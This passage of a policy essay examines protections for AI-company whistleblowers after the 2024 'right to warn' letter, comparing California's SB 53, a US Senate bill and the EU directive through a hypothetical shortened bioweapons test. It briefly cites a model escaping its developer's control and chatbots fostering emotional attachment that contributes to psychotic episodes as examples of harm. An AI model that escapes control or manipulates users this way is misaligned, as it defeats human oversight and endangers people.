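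By June OpenAI had promised not to cancel vested equity, so signing the letter was less risky than refusing the exit agreement had been, but it still carried some risk. CNBC, which Zvi quotes, reported that shareholders could sell only in rounds that OpenAI organised. In at least two rounds, former employees could sell up to $2 million of shares, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. OpenAI said that it now made everyone the same offers and did not expect to change this, but it did not promise to continue. Anyone who still held shares depended on the company's goodwill and would gain if it did well.

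Speaking out can also help a career, especially at AI safety organisations. AIWI, which Kokotajlo supports, lists the signatories' later jobs. Kokotajlo became executive director of the AI Futures Project, and Hilton became executive director of the Alignment Research Center. Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind. Ramana Kumar appears to be working on software that verifies Ethereum contracts, and Carroll Wainwright has not named his employer.

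Saunders and Daniel Ziegler later joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. This is the strongest reason to suspect their motives, particularly because Saunders and Kokotajlo had compared Anthropic's approach to SB 1047 favourably with OpenAI's. But Saunders and Kokotajlo also said they disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested to the bill. Ziegler had left OpenAI in 2021 and worked at two AI safety organisations before joining Anthropic. The letter's four principles would also have bound Anthropic. The two men's later jobs are poor evidence that they made their earlier statements to get hired there.

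Senator Josh Hawley made the opposite argument at the September hearing. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), he said that AI executives always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest" in their optimistic predictions, while the former insiders did not have "quite the vested interest" in painting a rosy picture. That is a good reason to hear from both groups, but not to believe former employees automatically, since they can have grudges, reputations to protect or plans to work for a competitor.

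### What motives can show

Motives matter most when a listener has to take someone's word for something. For example, few people outside OpenAI could check Saunders's claim that hundreds of engineers could have stolen the company's models. Murati's evidence is another example. She gave it while running her own AI company, in a lawsuit brought by the owner of another. A sensible listener would look for documents or other witnesses in both cases.

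The four principles are different, because anyone can read them and work out what they would permit. Their authors' interests don't determine whether they are good rules or whether the fourth is too broad, but those interests may suggest which clauses to read carefully. Most of the named signatories were former employees, for example, and the first principle would protect former employees' equity.

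Beliefs can also help predict how people would use a rule. Someone who thinks a new model might kill everyone will probably judge a disclosure necessary sooner than a colleague who doesn't. This is the most useful version of the "doomer" objection, and it makes Achiam's worry about employees acting on their own judgement more serious. But it supports having someone else assess the warning, whatever the employee believes. In the Bing case, reporters could press Microsoft for an answer without deciding whether Kokotajlo was too pessimistic about AI.

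## When may an employee disclose confidential risk information, and to whom?

Lawrence Lessig, the signatories' lawyer, described a basic legal gap in an article for CNN in June 2024. In Zvi's summary, employees have a right to report illegal activity, but no right to report unsafe activity that is legal. Lessig wanted companies to fill the gap by adopting the letter's principles. Zvi saw the gap as an argument for regulation too, because employees could report violations of a safety rule even if it were hard to enforce.

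When the letter was published, the most important legal protection for AI company employees was section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that the section prohibits employers from punishing staff who report a violation of any law or regulation, either to a government agency or inside the company. As an example of what the section doesn't cover, LawAI describes a company that releases a model even though its own tests show that the model can give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If no law forbids the release, section 1102.5 doesn't protect an employee who tells the government.

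Three measures address the gap: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Senate; and the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which extends to breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026 under that act's timetable. They differ on how serious a danger must be before an employee may report it, who may receive the report, and whether a contract or a trade-secret claim can block it.

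### Which dangers count

SB 53 protects an employee who reports a violation of SB 53 itself. It also protects some employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Under the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows such a violation or danger, so she is still protected if she makes an honest mistake.

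The threshold for "catastrophic" is high. Gantt, a Harvard law student who compared SB 53 with the federal bill, explains that the model must foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. LawAI's example would probably qualify, but Gantt's example of chatbots that foster emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes probably would not. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that ignores evidence that its model could carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below the $1 billion threshold.

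LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that any employee may report a violation, but only "covered employees" may report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, these incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. Someone who tests models for bioweapons risk is clearly a covered employee, but an engineer who sees the same test results while fixing a server probably isn't. Contractors and outside auditors have no such protection.

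*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The point about eligibility fits LawAI's description of an earlier draft, which covered contractors as well as employees. But that draft required a risk to more than 100 people, and legislators later lowered this threshold while reducing the number of people eligible for protection.

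The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, or any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety. The bill has no casualty threshold. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that the "substantial and specific danger" standard has protected federal employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. Bullock and Arnold expect the standard to exclude fears of "highly speculative future harms", which could include some of the worries about extinction that led people to sign the 2024 letter.

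The bill would also cover any security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, even if no one had tried. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's defences would seem to be covered, as would William Saunders's claim that hundreds of engineers could have taken GPT-4. Under SB 53, each would have to connect the weakness to a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act.

The EU directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, including conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, but it does not protect a report merely because it concerns a danger. The gap Lessig describes therefore exists in Europe too, though the AI Act narrows it by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

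### When a broken promise becomes a violation

California has similarly narrowed the gap, which may matter more to the 2024 debate than the catastrophe threshold. Jacob Hilton had worried about a company that broke its public promise to test a model properly, probably without breaking any law. SB 53 now requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Legislature, 2025), an analysis of a late version of the bill, lists the duty to "write, implement, comply" among its major provisions.

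A large developer that breaks its own framework therefore breaks the law, and an employee can report the violation without proving that anyone was in danger. She doesn't have to be a covered employee under SB 53, because that statute preserves other employees' right to report violations under section 1102.5, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*.

These frameworks have a weakness because companies write them themselves. Employees have much less to report if their company's framework promises "appropriate testing" than if it promises two weeks of testing. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* would go further by protecting reports to the government that a company had violated any of its public commitments.

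### Who may receive the information

SB 53's central clause protects disclosure to the state Attorney General, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. The U.S. Senate bill protects disclosure to regulators, law enforcement, members and committees of Congress, and people inside the company with similar powers. Neither protects disclosure to the press or the public. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes SB 53 as protecting employees "who warn the public", but the clause doesn't support that. The letter's signatories also wanted employees to be able to go to an independent expert organisation, which neither text mentions.

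It is less clear whether an employee may disclose to the board, because neither text names it. An employee who wrote to an outside director might have to argue that the director had authority over her or could investigate. SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. According to the National Law Review, the company must give the person who reported monthly updates and give officers and directors quarterly summaries. A company could therefore release a model before its directors read that someone had objected to the testing.

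LawAI recommended that a federal law set up a hotline or a designated office with experience handling sensitive AI information. The Senate bill would create neither. An employee could choose among many agencies, but she might pick one where nobody can understand a model evaluation.

Only the EU directive protects disclosure to the public, under conditions in its Article 15. A person may go public if she has reported to the authorities, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody has taken appropriate action within the deadline, normally three months, or six in justified cases. She may go public immediately if she reasonably believes the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She may also do so if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success.

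These conditions resemble the letter's fourth principle but add some details it left out. The directive has a deadline, and a court can decide whether the employee's belief was reasonable. People can still disagree about whether an authority's action was "appropriate".

The directive is also stricter than the letter's fourth principle. In Saunders's example of the principle working well, Eve talks to a reporter after her company ignores her for 30 days. The letter would let her go public because her company lacks a good internal process, but the directive would normally require her to try the authorities first. The directive also covers only breaches of law, while the fourth principle covers any risk. Because the directive is applied through the national laws of EU countries, an employee in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on it.

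### Contracts and trade secrets

LawAI warns that a company can use a broad nondisclosure agreement to get around a whistleblower law unless the law makes such agreements unenforceable. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce them against genuine whistleblowers, but an employee can't count on that when deciding whether to speak. In 2024, lawyers for the OpenAI whistleblowers invoked an existing exception, arguing in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements broke an SEC rule by not exempting reports to the agency about securities violations.

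SB 53 bars contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report. Under the Senate bill, no contract could waive an employee's rights, and an employer could not require her to arbitrate before seeking relief. The EU directive also bars waivers. These provisions do not cancel the whole nondisclosure agreement, so an American employee who may tell the Attorney General about a skipped test can still break her contract by telling a newspaper.

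Trade-secret law applies whether or not an employee has signed an agreement. LawAI explains that a company can sue an employee who wrongfully discloses a trade secret, and that the authorities can prosecute her. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given an employee immunity if she discloses the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, and does so solely to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law".

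Lessig's problem returns here because the immunity requires a suspected violation, so it doesn't cover technical evidence of a danger that breaks no law. The Senate bill might not solve this, because it protects only a "lawful act" of providing information and has no separate clause on trade secrets. A company could argue that handing over a secret without immunity was unlawful. The employee could reply that Congress meant to protect reports of danger, and a court would have to decide. If the company has broken its framework, SB 53 puts her in a much stronger position, because she can point to a suspected violation.

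The EU directive treats disclosure of a trade secret, including public disclosure, as lawful if the person meets the directive's conditions and reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. On this point, European law is close to the broad version of the fourth principle that Saunders described. The American immunity covers only reports made in confidence, which avoid most of the harm Joshua Achiam feared from publication.

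### The case of a shortened test

Suppose a large developer in California promises in its published framework to test every new model for bioweapons risk for two weeks before release. An employee on the testing team learns that managers ended one test after four days. She could give a general warning that she doesn't trust the testing, reveal only that the test ended ten days early, or hand over the technical results. The last column of the table assumes that she works in the EU and that the shortened test also breached the AI Act.

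| What she discloses | Board | California Attorney General | Newspaper, from California | Newspaper, from the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Doubtful protection, because she identifies no violation or danger | Doubtful protection, and little to investigate | No whistleblower protection, but no breach of confidentiality either | Little help from the directive, because she reveals no breach |
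| Bare fact | Protection for reporting a violation, if the directors count as permitted recipients | Protection, despite her nondisclosure agreement | No whistleblower protection; she risks dismissal and a lawsuit | Protection if the authorities failed to act in time or an exception applies |
| Technical results | Same as for the bare fact; the results stay inside the company | Protection, with trade-secret immunity if she reports in confidence and solely to expose the violation | No whistleblower protection; she also risks a trade-secret claim or prosecution | Same as for the bare fact, but only for results needed to reveal the breach |

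Achiam suggested protecting discussions of risk that contain no confidential material. The American rules, by contrast, give the strongest protection to specific evidence that an employee sends to the government in confidence.

If the two weeks were only an internal plan, the employee could no longer report that the company had broken its framework. She would need reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a catastrophic danger, but managers stopped the test that might have shown this. The Senate bill's lower threshold might not help her much either, since she would still need to identify a specific danger. In this case, a law that makes companies keep their published promises is more useful than a broad definition of danger.

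### The proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the Senate bill on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In July 2026, PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), still listed it as in committee.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same protections. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They say the amendment added contractors, but the original bill already covered them. The amendment would become law only if both chambers kept it in the final defence bill.

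The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of the House released the same month, also included whistleblower protections. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would restrict some state regulation for three years, so its exact wording could affect SB 53. The sponsors developed part of the wider plan into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on 23 July. In August, one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill beyond its referral to committees.

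### Do confidential channels work?

OpenAI has published its policy for raising concerns, so staff and outsiders can more easily see what the company has promised. But they can't tell from the policy whether managers act on reports or retaliate against the people who make them.

It can be hard to judge whether a dismissal was retaliation. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't establish the reason. Even if she could prove retaliation, a child-safety concern would probably not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so she might have to rely on other laws.

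The Senate bill would make such cases easier to prove by using the burdens of proof from a law that protects aviation whistleblowers. An employee would have to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she won, she could get her job back with double back pay.

Employees at other companies have made similar complaints. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI filed a lawsuit in June 2026, alleging that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot, Grok. These cases are weak evidence of how often internal reporting fails, because a report that leads a company to fix a problem may never become public.
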